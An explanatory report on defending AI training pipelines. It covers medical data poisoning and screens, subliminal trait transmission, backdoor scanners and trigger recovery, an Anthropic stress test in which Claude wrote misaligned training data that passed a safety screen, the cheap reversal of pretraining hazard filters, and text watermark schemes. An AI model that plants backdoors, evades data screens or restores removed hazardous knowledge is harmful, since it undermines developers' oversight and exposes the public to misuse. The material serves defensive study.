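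Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025) put the increase in harmful completions at 4.8% in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. TechSpot reported that standard tests missed the problem, with the poisoned models doing about as well as clean ones on all five medical benchmarks, and that neither instruction tuning nor careful prompting repaired them. But Graf and colleagues found that instruction tuning removed most of a planted brand preference. General instruction examples may contain too little specialised medicine to correct a false medical claim, but nobody has tested the two kinds of poison side by side.

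The team's remedy uses a knowledge graph, a database of accepted relationships such as which drug treats which disease. Software picks out the medical phrases in a model's answer and flags the answer if the graph contains no matching relationship. The check caught 91.9% of harmful content. Artsi and colleagues give its precision as 81.3%, so nearly one warning in five was wrong.

The share of warnings that are false would be much higher where harmful text is rare. If, for example, half of the test passages were harmful, the published figures would mean that the check wrongly flagged about 21% of the harmless ones. At that rate, about 96% of its warnings would be false in a collection where one passage in a hundred was harmful.

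Alber and colleagues applied the check to what the models wrote, so the 91.9% measures detection in model output, not in poisoned training documents. The same check could in principle screen training data, but a strict version would remove much of what makes medical literature worth training on, because new findings, abandoned theories and reports of errors don't match the accepted relationships.

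### Harmful data that looks harmless

All these screens judge what a document contains, and two lines of research show that harmful training data can look acceptable. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic ran a stress test, telling the company's model Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned. The data had to pass a safety screen, which Claude could practise against. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play.

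A screen can't reject all fiction, because models need to learn from stories that contain bad characters. The practice rounds suggest that it is more practical to avoid telling outside suppliers exactly which examples failed, since an attacker who can't see the screen's results has much less to learn from. Developers should also be suspicious of a supplier who keeps resubmitting revised versions of rejected data. Neither precaution would help against an insider or an AI system that has access to the screen.

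In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from training data that may show no sign of it, even to a careful reader. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), who introduced the term in *Subliminal Learning*, told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned a "student", another copy of the same base model, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. A misaligned teacher passed on harmful traits in the same way. Even after the team also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, the student gave harmful replies to nearly 10% of open-ended questions. Language models asked to look for the trait in the data couldn't reliably find it.

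A short piece of mathematics explains why the subject of the text matters so little. Let both models start from the same parameters, and let the teacher's special training shift them by a small amount Δ. On any given input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by roughly JΔ, where J is a table of how strongly each output responds to each parameter. Training the student to copy the teacher moves its parameters in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own shift is

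Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

A square is never negative, so a small step of copying can't take the student further from the teacher's shift, whether the text is about owls or only numbers. The argument requires both models to start from the same parameters, because a model with different starting parameters has a different J. Consistent with this, traits usually failed to pass between models built on different base models in the experiments.

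Tracking provenance is therefore a better defence here than screening. A developer who trains on machine-written text can record which model wrote it, test that model for unwanted traits, and avoid a teacher that shares the student's base model unless the teacher is trustworthy. Cloud and colleagues call for safety evaluations that look deeper than a model's behaviour. Because of the effect Clarke and colleagues found with number lists, any trial run should use the full data mixture intended for the real model, not the suspect data alone.

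### Testing the trained model for backdoors

The agencies suggest treating an abrupt change in a deployed system's performance as a sign of an attack. But a backdoor causes no such change until somebody uses its trigger, and ordinary benchmarks rarely include the trigger, so developers need to test for it directly.

The most complete public attempt is a scanner from Microsoft, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026). It relies on the observation that models memorise poisoned examples unusually well. When the scanner gives a model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, the model often reproduces text from its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 sampling settings, collects the strings that recur most in the output, and treats pieces of them as possible triggers.

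It then places each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes a score:

L(x) = average of (γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence)

The three Greek letters are adjustable weights. The attention term measures how much the model draws on the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. This tends to be low for a real trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately. Entropy measures how varied the possible outputs are, and it falls sharply when a trigger forces a fixed reply. The divergence term measures how likely the model's normal answer remains once the candidate is present. A real trigger lowers all three. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and tests whether any of them sharply changes the model's behaviour.

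The scanner caught 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) with backdoors that produce a fixed sentence, and flagged none of 13 clean ones. It also caught five of six models with a harder backdoor, which makes a model write insecure code. It doesn't need the exact trigger, since part of the trigger is often enough to set off the behaviour. In one of the five insecure-code cases, the string it found looked nothing like the original trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. It missed the remaining poisoned models because it failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or ranked it too low.

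Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. If the true rate were 20%, 13 clean models would still produce no false alarms about 5% of the time (0.8^13). An organisation that scans hundreds of downloaded models should first test the scanner on a larger set of models it has good reason to trust.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models that had learned their backdoors during fine-tuning, where the poisoned examples make up much of what the model has recently seen. It is not known whether 250 documents scattered through a pretraining dataset would leak as readily. The scanner assumes nothing about the trigger, but its last step requires some idea of the harm. The team used one measure of changed behaviour for backdoors that produce fixed sentences and a code-security tool for those that produce insecure code, and somebody would have to design another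 measure for, say, biased summaries. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's files, so it can't examine a model available only as an online service, and that it may miss triggers planted as ownership marks.

Triggers based on meaning are a further difficulty. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise instead of a fixed string. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the poisoned model was related to the backdoor. The sampling was simpler than Microsoft's and tested only the scanner's starting assumption, but a scanner that looks for recurring strings would have little relevant text to search. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover meaning-based triggers from a model's internal activity. Their methods worked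 on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though the researchers already knew what the backdoor did.

Other detectors look for traces of the backdoor in the model's weights rather than for its trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that compares the changes fine-tuning made to a model's weights with the changes in clean models. Its original version wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. After a correction for the overall size of the changes, it flagged none of the six and still caught all 50 backdoored models. The original false alarm rate was measured only on models trained in one way, so it did not reveal this problem. Anyone buying a detector should therefore ask how the clean models in its tests were trained. Further corrections may be needed, because the alarm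 threshold for one of the three model families is based on a single clean model.

Defenders can also monitor the model while it runs. Probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, have been very good at detecting when a backdoor takes effect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a score above 99% on a measure of how reliably a probe ranks triggered cases above normal ones. Those results come from models that researchers had deliberately backdoored, and the same review concludes that no current method can certify a model as clean. A clean scan lowers the odds of a backdoor, but how much depends on how closely the backdoor resembles those used to test the scanner.

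### Repairing or retraining

A developer's options for dealing with a backdoor depend mainly on whether it has found the trigger. If it has, it can fine-tune the model to answer normally when the trigger appears. It can then test variations of the trigger to check that the behaviour is gone, since fine-tuning may stop the model responding to one exact string while similar strings still work.

Attempts to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger have had mixed results. Backdoors can survive ordinary safety training, and Bullwinkel and colleagues cite work by Hubinger and colleagues (2024) in which adversarial training, which trains a model on prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour, made them harder to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points to better results from a variant that disturbs the model's internal activity instead of its prompts. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes using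 reinforcement learning to teach a poisoned model to state its own trigger, which would make the backdoor easier to remove. Even if the bad behaviour stops after a repair, a developer who never learned the trigger can't test directly whether the backdoor is gone.

Retraining on cleaned data is more certain, provided the developer can identify the poison. The records from the first steps help the developer choose where to restart. C2PA recommends signed metadata for each intermediate version of a model, listing the previous version and the data added since, so a developer can return to the last version that predates the bad data. This is usually cheap when the poison is in the fine-tuning data, because a bank can drop the supplier, return to the base model and fine-tune again on the remaining examples.

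Poison in the pretraining data takes much more computation to remove. Developers normally shuffle those data, so the poisoned documents are spread through the whole run and even an early version of the model may have seen some of them. Retraining a model like the larger Olmo 3 from scratch would take roughly a million chip-hours. A developer may reasonably prefer to fine-tune against a known trigger and keep monitoring the model, at least where a remaining backdoor could do little damage.

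## Filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data

A model can learn dangerous information from training data that nobody has tampered with. Published research on viruses is accurate and written in good faith, so checks for data poisoning don't flag it, but some of it could help a person build a biological weapon. Filtering removes such text by subject, so that the model never learns the subject and still lacks that knowledge after release.

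### From a word list to a classifier

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes such a filter in unusual detail. The filter targets harmless biology that overlaps with what a weapon-maker would need, as a safe stand-in for the dangerous material.

The first stage searches every document for technical terms on a list. To build the list, a language model extracted terms from about 15,000 research papers that experts had already marked as relevant, and a second pass kept only terms that pointed to biological risk on their own. The team also dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers, which left 6,178. This stage keeps any document with fewer than two of the terms, which was 91.6% of documents in pretraining.

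The keyword list caught 98% of the hazardous documents in a test collection, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. It includes ordinary terms such as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine", so it flags many harmless medical documents.

In the second stage, a small language model scores each flagged document from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be hazardous. The team trained this classifier on about 198,000 labelled documents. Hazardous facts can also appear outside scientific papers, so the training examples included papers rewritten as lectures, exams and articles.

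The developer then picks a threshold and removes every document that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more hazardous text but also discards more useful text. In the last part of pretraining, which contained extra science, the word list alone would remove 9.4% of documents. Adding the classifier cut that to 5.0% at a threshold of 0.0105, and to 2.0% at 0.5. The team mostly used 0.0105, which discards a document even if the classifier gives it only about a 1% chance of being hazardous.

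A hazard filter's false alarms do more harm than a poison screen's because they fall mostly on neighbouring subjects, whereas a poison screen's may be spread over many. A developer who filters for pathogens should therefore check the model's grasp of ordinary biology and medicine as well as its average score. Running both filtering stages on all the data, including building the classifier, added only 0.83% to the computation for training one model.

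### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They tested them on WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-choice questions on biology relevant to weapons. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% right on the original test, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone and added a harder format in which the model never sees the choices side by side. Guessing gets about 25% in either format.

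| Filter | Biothreat questions, multiple choice | Biothreat questions, harder format | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list, then classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Both filters reduced scores on the harder format to chance. The filtered models still beat chance by ten points on multiple choice, perhaps because they had learned both some of the biology and how to handle such questions. The general averages differ by less than two points, and most of the apparent gain in the bottom row comes from a test of guessing a passage's last word. These results therefore don't show that filtering makes a model better.

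Filtering had a smaller effect in Anthropic's experiments. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A large model given written instructions was the most accurate on test documents. But when the team used it to double-check a smaller classifier's choices, a model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The team suspects that the test documents, which were machine-written, were too different from real web pages. Anyone choosing a filter should therefore test it on real pages from the dataset, and preferably train a small model on the filtered data.

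The smaller classifier worked better alone. It lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss elsewhere. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction because they measure from the 25% that guessing would score:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

The absolute drop is 2.9 points, and the unfiltered model had little knowledge of the subject to begin with, so the experiment is better evidence that a filter can leave other skills intact than that it removes much dangerous knowledge.

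Developers disclose little about their training data or how they filter it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that the documents released with models often omit how much data the developer filtered out. A claim to filter training data can also refer to something other than removing dangerous knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexually explicit content, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work. To judge a filter, a buyer needs to know which subjects it covered, what share of the data it removed, and how the model then scored on those subjects.

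### Filtering words instead of documents

A harmless document can contain a few hazardous sentences, and a document filter must either keep them or remove the whole document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead, using medicine as the unwanted subject. In one version, the medical tokens stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaces them.

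The researchers measured the effect of filtering by how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, removing whole documents made the model only as good as an unfiltered one trained with about a thirtieth of the computing power. Replacing individual tokens made it only as good as one trained with a seven-thousandth. Prediction improves slowly with computing power, so the difference in the text would be less dramatic than the second figure suggests. Still, the filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, and token filtering only slightly reduced their performance in biology.

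A model trained without dangerous knowledge might also fail to recognise questions it should refuse. In Rathi and Radford's test, the model trained with blank markers learned to refuse medical questions about twice as reliably as the unfiltered model, and rarely refused anything else. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

Token filtering depends heavily on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of them, even a small rise in the error rate made the filter much less effective. Lowering the filter's threshold can compensate, but it also weakens the model's other abilities to some extent.

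### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Another approach lets the model learn the hazardous subject, but only in parameters that the developer can later delete. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the developer reserves a small share of the model's parameters before training. Text labelled hazardous can change only the reserved parameters. For text labelled safe, the training software switches the reserved parameters off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Text whose label is uncertain can change any parameter. After training, the developer deletes the reserved parameters by setting them to zero.

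This copes better with labelling mistakes than filtering does. Once the reserved part has specialised in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject seems to change mainly that part too. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested this with a related design in which each layer adds up the outputs of a core and several optional modules:

output = core(h) + m₁ × module₁(h) + m₂ × module₂(h) + …

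Here h is the layer's input, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. The modules covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. With half the labels missing, a model with the relevant modules off predicted text on those subjects as well as an ordinary model that had completed 60% of its training. A model trained on filtered data did as well as an ordinary model that had completed 85%, because the filter had to treat all the unlabelled text as safe.

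A single training run also yields several versions of the model, so a developer could give vetted virologists the full version and everyone else a restricted one. Filtering would need a separate run for each version. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, the single-run method needed about 6% more computation to reach the same general ability. Roland and colleagues tested models of up to 5 billion parameters, but don't know whether the separation survives instruction tuning. They also warn that clean separation may be impossible where harmful and useful skills overlap heavily.

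### How long the ignorance lasts

The case for filtering the training data of open-weight models rests on a comparison with unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. Proud and Fram (2026) tested a range of unlearning methods on harmless targets in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, and none was both selective and durable. When they removed a model's skill in the programming language Perl by editing a single layer, training on eight examples restored at least half of the lost performance.

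O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on the biology papers the filter was meant to exclude, and the models resisted relearning the material for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps, often fewer. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to disrupt its processing of harmful text. Shilov and colleagues' smaller models needed 85 to 92 million tokens to relearn biology after filtering, 92 million after the reserved parameters were deleted, and 13 million after a leading unlearning method.

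Training on 300 million tokens costs very little, though. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that an attacker could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* filter for under $100 of computing time. Their experiments removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for about $80 at most, even in the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle in much larger models, but nobody has shown this.

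Obtaining suitable text is probably the stronger barrier, and both estimates assume that the attacker already has it. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and assembling genuinely dangerous material would take rarer expertise. How much this barrier protects varies by subject. Most viral protein sequences are already public, so filtering them out gives little protection on its own against an attacker who can fine-tune a model.

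Researchers are trying to make removed knowledge harder to relearn. *DETER* (2026) adds training steps during pretraining that make the model worse at the unwanted subject, though only in models of about a billion parameters or fewer. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) moves hazardous knowledge in an already trained model into new parts and then deletes those parts, so a developer wouldn't have to start again. After 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, the model's WMDP-Bio score rose from 32.4% to 42.8%, compared with a rise from 44.1% to 78.3% for the best unlearning method. Ordinary fine-tuning is a milder test than a deliberate attack, so these figures don't show that the method is as durable as filtering.

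### Image models and the LAION-5B case

Developers have to remove some material from a dataset whatever effect it has on the model. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a list of billions of image addresses and captions that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports 3,226 suspected items, 1,008 of them confirmed by outside organisations. LAION, the nonprofit behind the list, took it down.

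Eight months later, LAION released a cleaned version made with help from Stanford and anti-abuse organisations in Canada and Britain, as ABC News reported in *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. According to The Decoder, LAION had removed 2,236 links that matched its partners' lists, including the 1,008 from the Stanford report. Matching against lists finds only material that somebody has already identified. The new release also did not change models already trained on the old one.

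Removing every abuse image from a dataset would not stop a model from generating new ones, because it could still combine what it learned from adult pornography and from innocent photographs of children. Fortune (2023) reported that researchers had thought image generators produced abuse images only in this way, before the discovery that some models had also trained on real abuse. To prevent such combinations, a developer would have to remove one of those two kinds of image completely. Explicit adult content is the obvious choice, since most image generators don't need it but do need pictures of children.

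Filtering has a similar limit in language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that it seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that models learn precise scientific facts from a small set of documents, but can learn a tendency such as writing abuse from ordinary language. If so, a developer should filter out dangerous knowledge and rely on later training and monitoring to control behaviour.

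### Can a capable model recover what the filter removed?

Critics of filtering argue that a capable enough model will look up the missing facts or work them out. They are largely right about looking them up. When O'Brien and colleagues put a paper's abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with text supplied in the prompt.

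Rathi and Radford reply that anyone who can give a model the right page can also read it themselves, so the model adds little. This is fairly convincing for single facts, but less so for a model that can read hundreds of papers and explain to a novice how they fit together. They add that a model without the background knowledge would have to reason at length about the subject, which gives monitoring software more to catch. But that helps only when the developer runs the model, because someone who has downloaded the weights can leave the monitoring out.

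There is less evidence on whether models can infer what the filter removed. In Maiwald and colleagues' experiments, removing some virus families had little effect on the others, which suggests that the models learned each family mainly from its own data. But fine-tuning a filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter permits, closed 63% of its original gap in predicting how mutations affect viral proteins.

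In all three sets of experiments that varied model size, filtering was more effective in larger models, but the largest had 5 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which may learn a subject from the few examples a filter misses. A developer releasing a large open-weight model therefore can't rely on results from small ones and should test the filtered model itself, both by fine-tuning it as an attacker would and by putting the missing information in the prompt.

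## Putting a watermark in generated text

Developers finish filtering before they release a model, whereas a text watermark is added each time the model generates text. The watermark relies on a random step in ordinary text generation. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the generating software draws one at random according to those probabilities.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) uses the example "The weather today was cold and". Suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of 50%, "grey" 30% and "damp" 20%. The software generates a random number between 0 and 1, then picks "overcast" if the number is below 0.5, "grey" if it is between 0.5 and 0.8, and "damp" otherwise. It adds that word to the text and repeats the process for the next word.

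Sampling settings change the probabilities before the draw. A temperature below 1 favours the most likely tokens. At 0.5, the probability of "overcast" rises to 66%, and close to 0 the software picks it almost every time. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling draws only from the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

A watermark uses a secret key to bias the model's random choice of each word, and the detector checks whether the words in a text fit the key better than they would by chance.

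### Favouring a secret list of words

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed favouring a list of "green" tokens that changes at every step. For each new token, the software does the following:

1. Seed a random number generator with the secret key and the previous token.
2. Use the generator to put a fixed share γ of the vocabulary on the green list.
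3. Add a bonus δ to the model's score for every green token, which multiplies its probability by e^δ.
4. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and draw a token as usual.

If green tokens held a share q of the probability before the bonus, they hold this share afterwards:

q′ = q·e^δ / (1 − q + q·e^δ)

With q = 0.25 and δ = 2, the green share rises from 25% to 71%.

The detector rebuilds the green list at each position and counts the green tokens, G, among the T tokens of the text. Someone writing without the key hits the green list only by chance, so each token is green with probability γ. A single yes-or-no outcome of this kind has a mean of γ and a variance of γ(1 − γ). If the tokens are independent, means and variances add up, so G has a mean of γT and a variance of Tγ(1 − γ). The test measures how many standard deviations the count is above its mean:

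z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

By chance alone, a text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.25 would contain about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √37.5, or 6.12. If it contains 80, the score is 30 / 6.12, or about 4.9. Under the normal approximation, a score that high occurs by chance about once in two million texts, but the exact binomial probability is about one in 450,000.

Repetition breaks the assumption that tokens are independent. If a text repeats a phrase twenty times and one pair of words in it happens to be green, a naive detector counts that pair as twenty pieces of evidence instead of one. Detectors therefore usually count each combination of context and token only once.

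Averaged over all possible keys, the green list makes likely words slightly rarer and unlikely words slightly more common. Suppose there are only two candidates, "grey" at 80% and "overcast" at 20%. With γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, "grey" rises to 97% when it alone is green and falls to 35% when only "overcast" is green. The fall is bigger than the rise, so "grey" averages about 75% over all keys.

### Replacing the random numbers

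In 2022, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a method that avoids this shift. It leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and replaces the random numbers in the draw with numbers computed from the key. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of a die. The moves look just as random, but someone who knows that pi was used can check them afterwards.

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal2*, a paper on Meta's text watermark, set out the algorithm. The software combines the key, the last few tokens and each candidate token v to compute a number r_v between 0 and 1. It then picks the candidate with the highest value of

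r_v^(1/p_v)

where p_v is the candidate's probability. If "overcast" gets 0.6, "grey" 0.9 and "damp" 0.5, the values are 0.36, 0.70 and 0.03, so the software picks "grey".

The token with the highest r_v^(1/p_v) is also the one with the lowest −ln(r_v)/p_v. If r_v is uniformly random, −ln(r_v)/p_v behaves like the waiting time for an event that occurs at rate p_v. Among several independent events of this kind, each occurs first with a probability equal to its share of the total rate. The rates here add up to 1, so each token is chosen with exactly its original probability p_v.

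The detector recomputes r for every token in the text and adds up the scores −ln(1 − r). In unmarked text, each score averages 1 with a standard deviation of 1. In marked text, the chosen tokens tend to have high values of r, so they score higher. For example, if the model has two equally likely candidates, the chosen one has the larger of two random numbers and scores 1.5 on average. Over 200 such choices, the total would be about 300, which is seven standard deviations above the 200 expected in unmarked text.

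The drawback is that the key and the preceding tokens fully determine the next token, so a user who asks the same question twice gets the same answer.

### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google DeepMind published SynthID-Text in *Nature* in 2024. It picks each token with a knockout tournament:

1. Draw 2^m candidates from the model's probabilities. A likely token may appear many times.
2. Use the key and the last few tokens to assign every token a 0 or a 1 for each of m rounds.
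3. Pair up the candidates. A candidate with a 1 beats a candidate with a 0, and ties are settled at random.
4. Pair up the winners using the next round's digits, and continue until one candidate is left.

Thirty rounds would require more than a billion candidates, so the software calculates the effect of each round instead of playing it. Let g(x) be token x's digit for the round and q the total probability of all tokens with a 1. The round changes x's probability from p(x) to

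p′(x) = p(x) · (1 + g(x) − q)

If "grey" has a 1 in our example and the other two words have a 0, then q is 0.3. "Grey" rises to 51%, "overcast" falls to 35% and "damp" to 14%. Another key would give different digits, but each digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Over all keys, g(x) and q therefore both average one half, and p′(x) averages p(x). Each round uses fresh digits, so this average still holds after the last round.

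Google's developer documentation places the watermarking step after top-k and top-p sampling, so a token that those settings excluded can't be chosen. A simple detector averages the tokens' digits. The average is close to 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text. The open-source version described in Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* detects the mark with a trained classifier.

### What stays the same on average

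Aaronson's method and the tournament are distortion-free only on average over keys, and a provider normally uses one key for a long time. With one key, the model may consistently choose "grey" over "overcast" after a particular run of words, though it will do the opposite after others.

A watermarking method can also preserve each word's probability on average and still distort the probabilities of whole answers. Suppose the same context of a few words comes up twice in one answer, and the model gives "grey" a 30% chance of coming next both times. Ordinary sampling picks "grey" both times in 9% of answers. If the software reuses the same keyed numbers, the two choices always match, so "grey" is picked both times in 30% of answers. SynthID-Text avoids this by sampling normally whenever a context repeats. The distribution of whole answers is then correct, but the repeated positions carry no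 mark. Such positions are common in long reasoning texts, where Sander and colleagues found that 16% of positions repeated an earlier three-token context when the task was answering everyday questions, and 34% when it was programming.

| Method | What the key does | Average word choice | Choice left once key and context are fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured list | Raises the odds of listed tokens | Shifts slightly | Usually most of it |
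| Aaronson's | Decides the token | Unchanged | None |
| SynthID-Text | Decides matches between candidates | Unchanged | Some, but less with more rounds |

### Why short and exact texts carry little signal

All these methods need a reasonable amount of text. If a share s of the tokens is green, the z formula becomes

z = (s − γ)·√T / √(γ(1 − γ))

so the score grows with the square root of the length. The 200-token example had 40% green tokens and scored 4.9. With the same share, a 50-token text scores only 2.4. The length needed also rises steeply as the share falls. Reaching a score of 4 takes about 133 tokens at 40% green, but 1,200 tokens at 30%.

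Watermarks also need real choices between words. Anthropic's example is a sentence that names Newton's most famous work as *Principia*, after which only "Mathematica" is correct. If the model gives a token 99% and the token isn't green, a bonus of δ = 2 still leaves it at 93%. In Aaronson's method, a certain token wins whatever its number is, so it scores 1 on average, the same as in unmarked text. If only a tenth of the tokens in a 200-token text offer two equal choices and the rest are certain, the expected total is 210, compared with 200 for unmarked text, which is a difference of less than one standard deviation. A tournament round raises the expected digit by q(1 − q), which is zero when one token has all the probability.

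Code is often this predictable, and *An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method* (2024) attributes low z-scores on code to the small number of green tokens in it. Anthropic says that code carries less of its watermark than other text, and that comments in the code have more room for it. When Claude proofreads an essay, it may choose only a handful of the words, too few for the watermark to be detected, whereas it chooses every word of a translation.

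How often a detector finds a watermark depends on the kind of text. Sander and colleagues set their detectors to flag one unmarked text in a thousand and found SynthID-Text's mark in 89% of 200-token answers to everyday questions, but in only 50% of 256-token programming answers. In *EntroBench*, Qin, Tu and colleagues compared eight watermarking methods on seven tasks with three levels of predictability and found that the methods tended to perform inconsistently across the levels. A buyer should therefore ask for the detection rate on the kind of text the organisation handles.

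A detector can partly compensate by using a second language model to identify tokens that the context makes nearly certain and giving those tokens less weight. This raised detection by 4 to 23 percentage points at 200 tokens in Sander and colleagues' tests, but the detector has to run a language model as well as hold the key.

### Claude's watermark

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that new Claude models would mark their text with a version of SynthID-Text, and has since been adding the mark to older models. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the supported models, which include Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2.

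Text from six older models (Opus 3, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5) may not reliably carry the watermark if the temperature, top-p or top-k setting differs from the default. Anthropic doesn't explain why. A low temperature weakens any watermark of this type because it makes word choice less random, but that can't explain why only some models have this limitation. A company that relies on the watermark and uses one of these models should keep the default settings or move to a newer model.

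Anthropic has not published detection rates for Claude's watermark by text length or subject. Google's results for SynthID-Text are only a rough guide, since Claude uses its own version of the method and assigns different probabilities to words.

### OpenAI's textGrain

OpenAI introduced its own method, textGrain, in October 2026 with *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. It addresses the loss of variety in Aaronson's method by limiting how much of the model's randomness the key can take away. The measure of randomness is entropy, which is zero when one token is certain and highest when all candidates are equally likely:

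H = −Σ p_v · log₂(p_v)

*AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026) includes a simplified example from an interview with Li Xiang, who is listed first on OpenAI's technical report. Suppose a model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Half of the watermark keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged across all keys, each word still has a 50% chance. Under any one key, the entropy of the choice falls from 1 bit to 0.88, a loss of about 12%. OpenAI calls the permitted loss the entropy budget.

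A real vocabulary has far more than two candidates, so the method needs a way to spend the budget efficiently. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, describe how it works:

1. The key and the preceding tokens sort the vocabulary into B blocks and fill a table of B rows and m columns with random numbers.
2. The software spreads the model's probability over the table. Each row must add up to the model's probability for that block, and each column to 1/m.
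3. Among all the ways of doing this, it finds the one that puts the most probability on high numbers without exceeding the entropy budget.
4. The key selects a column. The software draws a block according to the probabilities in that column, then a token from the block according to the model's own probabilities.

The row condition leaves the average word choice unchanged, because averaging over the columns recovers each block's original probability. The last draws use fresh randomness, so the same question can still get different answers. The detector looks up the random number for each token's block, converts it to a value between 0 and 1, and adds up the same kind of score as in Aaronson's method.

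*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI's published detection rates for unedited text at a target false positive rate of 1%. The detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) on psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages (roughly 300 words). OpenAI called the rates "substantially lower" for subjects with less flexible wording, such as mathematics.

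Detection improves with length a little less than the square-root rule predicts. If every passage carried the same signal per token, a detector that caught 80% of passages at 200 tokens would catch about 98% at 400, rather than the reported 95%. One possible explanation is that some psychology passages leave the model much less choice than others, which would make them hard to detect even when they are fairly long.

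Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that textGrain is harder to detect than Aaronson's method when text is very predictable. Let Δ be the chance that the model picks something other than its most likely token. In an unedited text of n tokens, Aaronson's watermark is detectable in principle if Δ is well above 1/n, but textGrain's only if Δ is well above 1/√n. For a text of 10,000 tokens, these limits are on the order of 0.01% and 1%. The difference comes from textGrain's fixed number of columns, not its entropy budget, since a toy method with the same budget remained detectable where textGrain did not. Adding columns would help but would require more computation per token.

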